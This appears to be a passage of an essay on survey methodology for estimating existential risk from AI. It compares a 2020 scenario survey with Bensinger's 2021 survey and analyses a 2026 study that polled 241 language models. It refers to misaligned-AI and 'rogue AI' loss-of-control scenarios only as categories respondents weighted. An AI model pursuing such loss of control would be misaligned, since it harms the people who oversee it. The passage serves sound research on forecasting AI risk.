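In the 2020 scenario survey, the mean for each of the five named scenarios was close to 16.7%, the share each would get from an equal split among six options. Taken alone, this looks like a clear case of partition dependence.

But averages can also be nearly equal when people disagree. If six equal camps each gave 50% to a different option and 10% to each of the other five, every option would have a mean of 16.7%, a median of 10%, and an average distance from the mean of about 11 points. The real survey had medians of 10–12.5% for the named scenarios and average distances of 9–18 points, so strong disagreement would explain its similar means quite well without anybody drifting towards equal shares.

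The individual answers can limit how strong the drift was. Suppose each answer is a blend, with a weight w on the equal share and the rest on what the person believes:

answer = w × 16.7% + (1 − w) × belief.

Suppose each answer is a weighted average of an equal share, 16.7% for each of the six scenarios, and the respondent's own estimate, with weight w on the equal share. Even someone who thinks a scenario is impossible would then give it w × 16.7%, so an answer of 10% or less requires a weight of no more than 0.6. Nearly two-thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, so this limit applies to most of them. For each scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, which requires a weight of 0.36 or less. A milder pull toward equal shares fits all the published figures, and Fox and Clemen's studies of experts make it likely.

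A mild drift toward an equal split would hardly change the estimate for the three scenarios with misaligned AI. They got about 49% between them, and an equal split across the six options would give them 50%. If the equal split has a weight of 0.6, the belief behind an answer of 49% is (49% − 30%) / 0.4 = 47.5%.

The same person would have answered differently with a different list. Suppose Clarke and colleagues had added four more options, such as permanent dictatorship, competition between obedient AIs, conflict between AI systems and the slow loss of human values. Misalignment would then be three of ten options, an equal share of 30%. Someone with the same 47.5% belief and the same 0.6 weight on the equal share would give misalignment 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 37%. With a weight of 0.3, the figure would be about 42%. Respondents would probably have given coordination failures a larger share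 if the survey had listed more of them, though this weighted average is a simplification and nobody has measured the weight for AI researchers.

The fault-tree result suggests the same thing, since people tend to give missing causes too little probability and coordination failures make up much of what the 2020 list left out. However, the median answer for "other scenarios" was 20%, higher than for any named option, so these respondents didn't simply forget the unlisted causes. Still, a residual branch can grow a good deal and remain far too small, as it did when car owners gave it 8% with the full diagram and at most 23% with half the faults missing.

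The allocation format used by Clarke and colleagues has one advantage over the 2023 survey's design. Respondents divided probability among scenarios for a catastrophe they had to assume had happened, so no scenario could come out more likely than the catastrophe itself. The drawback is that their answers depend on which scenarios were listed.

### Why one survey gave 10% and the next gave 30%

The 2020 survey's median for any existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%. Nine months later, the median in Bensinger's survey for misaligned AI alone was 30%. As in the 2023 survey, the narrower question got the higher estimate, but the gap here was larger. The median respondent in 2020 attributed half of the total risk to misaligned scenarios, which implies an estimate of about 5% for misaligned AI, a sixth of the figure in Bensinger's survey.

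In this case, respondents were not randomly assigned to questions, so the surveys differed in several ways at once, and we can only guess how much each difference contributed to the gap. Soon after Bensinger published his results, he and one of the people who ran the 2020 survey discussed the gap and suggested several explanations.

Respondents to the 2020 survey estimated the chance of an "existential catastrophe", while respondents to Bensinger's survey estimated the chance that the future's value would be "drastically less than it could have been". The two phrases were meant to cover much the same thing, but the 2020 survey's organiser thought Bensinger's sounded more likely. Some people may also have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction alone, despite the definition they were given, which would have lowered the 2020 figure.

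Bensinger's respondents typed in a number, while the 2020 respondents chose from a list of 33 percentages that began at 0.0001%. Fourteen of the options were below 10%, only two were above 90%, and the middle option was 20%. Bensinger argued that such a list makes low answers look normal. He had to scroll down three pages to see 65%, though he doubted that the order of the options mattered much. His point about the spacing fits Fox and Clemen's finding that people shift their estimates towards whatever bands a questionnaire offers.

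MIRI's staff, who gave the highest estimates, made up 19% of those who named an employer in Bensinger's 2021 survey and 2% in the 2020 one. Their larger share can't fully explain the higher mean in 2021. With a 2% share, the 2021 mean among people who named an employer would have fallen from about 38% to 29%, which is still above the 2020 mean of 23%. The median among people at other named employers was 26%. Bensinger also thought that the 2020 sample had fewer AI researchers and more people from small organisations, some of which didn't focus mainly on advanced AI.

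**The sponsor.** Knowing that Bensinger worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high may have pushed some respondents towards higher answers. Social pressure can also push answers lower. One person who took the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% to questions that they expected respected colleagues to answer with 10%. They gave their real number anyway, but others may have lowered theirs.

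Bensinger added that his survey was much shorter, which might have attracted busier or less interested people, and both sides allowed for random noise.

The sample is the only one of these explanations that can be tested with the published numbers, and it accounts for perhaps half of the difference between the means. The definitions, the scale or the sponsor could explain the rest, but the two surveys provide no way to separate their effects. Giving half of Bensinger's respondents the 2020 scale would have been an easy way to test the scale's effect, although with 44 people only a very large effect would have been detectable.

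Some readers still found the size of the gap puzzling. One, who had collected earlier estimates of AI risk, ranked Bensinger's results about fourth highest of fifteen. Bensinger suspected that optimists are more willing to publish a number under their own names, because people who say "low, but worth worrying about" sound like sober scientists and people who say "probably" sound like cranks. The reader objected that three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower estimates than Bensinger's.

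Reusing a question from an earlier survey doesn't guarantee comparable answers either. The organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted the general extinction question from the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors* reported a median answer of 5%, while *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band. The organisers list reasons much like Bensinger's: the audience had chosen to come, the question had an extra phrase about AI development being "unimpeded", people picked a band instead of writing a number, and AI had improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

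### Asking 241 language models for one cause

The newest attempt to attach a cause to an extinction estimate used no human respondents. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the general question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models, word for word, five times at every reasoning setting each model offers. The models also had to choose the most likely primary cause from four, in an order that changed at random:

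- Loss of control, or "rogue AI", because agents far more intelligent than people are hard to control.
- An "AI race", in which competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe AI or hand control to it.
- Organisational failures, such as accidents at a developer with a weak safety culture.
- Malicious use.

The median probability was 10%. At their default settings, the models chose loss of control in 88% of answers, an AI race in 10%, organisational failures in 1% and malicious use in almost none.

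The 88% is a share of answers, so it doesn't show that 88% of AI risk is technical. A model that attributed 40% of the danger to loss of control, 35% to the race and 25% to everything else would choose loss of control, and so would a model that attributed 99% to it. If all 241 models split the danger the first way, the published result would be 100% for loss of control. The prompt stated that the causes can interact but told the models to pick the most important one, so a disaster with two necessary causes could still get only one label.

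The hundred imagined futures show how arbitrary that label can be. Of the 30 catastrophes, ten were purely technical failures, 13 were purely coordination failures, and seven were both, because a developer rushed out a system with a fixable flaw. Loss of control accounts for 17 of the 30 if it includes those seven, but only ten if they are attributed to the race. Two respondents who agree about every one of the futures could therefore give opposite answers when forced to name one cause.

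The 2020 averages are just as sensitive. A person with those average views who put all three misaligned-AI scenarios under loss of control would give it 49% of the total and clearly choose it. But Kauk's description of an AI race includes companies that automate work for profit until society depends on the systems, which is very close to Part 1 of *What failure looks like*. Counting both Part 1 and war under the race gives each cause about 31%, and any competition included in "other" would make the race the top choice. So the models' 88% doesn't show that they disagree with the human researchers, who were never asked to choose.

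The 241 answers also provide less evidence than 241 independent answers would, because language models learn from overlapping text. Kauk notes that this text may include the 2023 survey's question and the published answers to it. The models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Their probabilities also varied much less than those of the 1,321 human researchers. The middle 90% of models gave probabilities between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the same range for the researchers was 0% to 70%. Models released since March 2026 agreed with one another more closely than older models did.

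Averaging many answers doesn't remove an error they share. If the errors in n answers have a pairwise correlation of r, the average is only as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent answers. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Nobody knows the real correlation, but models trained on the same writing about AI risk, where rogue AI is a common subject, would probably repeat its emphasis. Kauk concludes that the answers are not independent judgments. To find out how much they depend on human polls, Kauk suggests training some models without the published estimates and checking whether their answer is still 10%.
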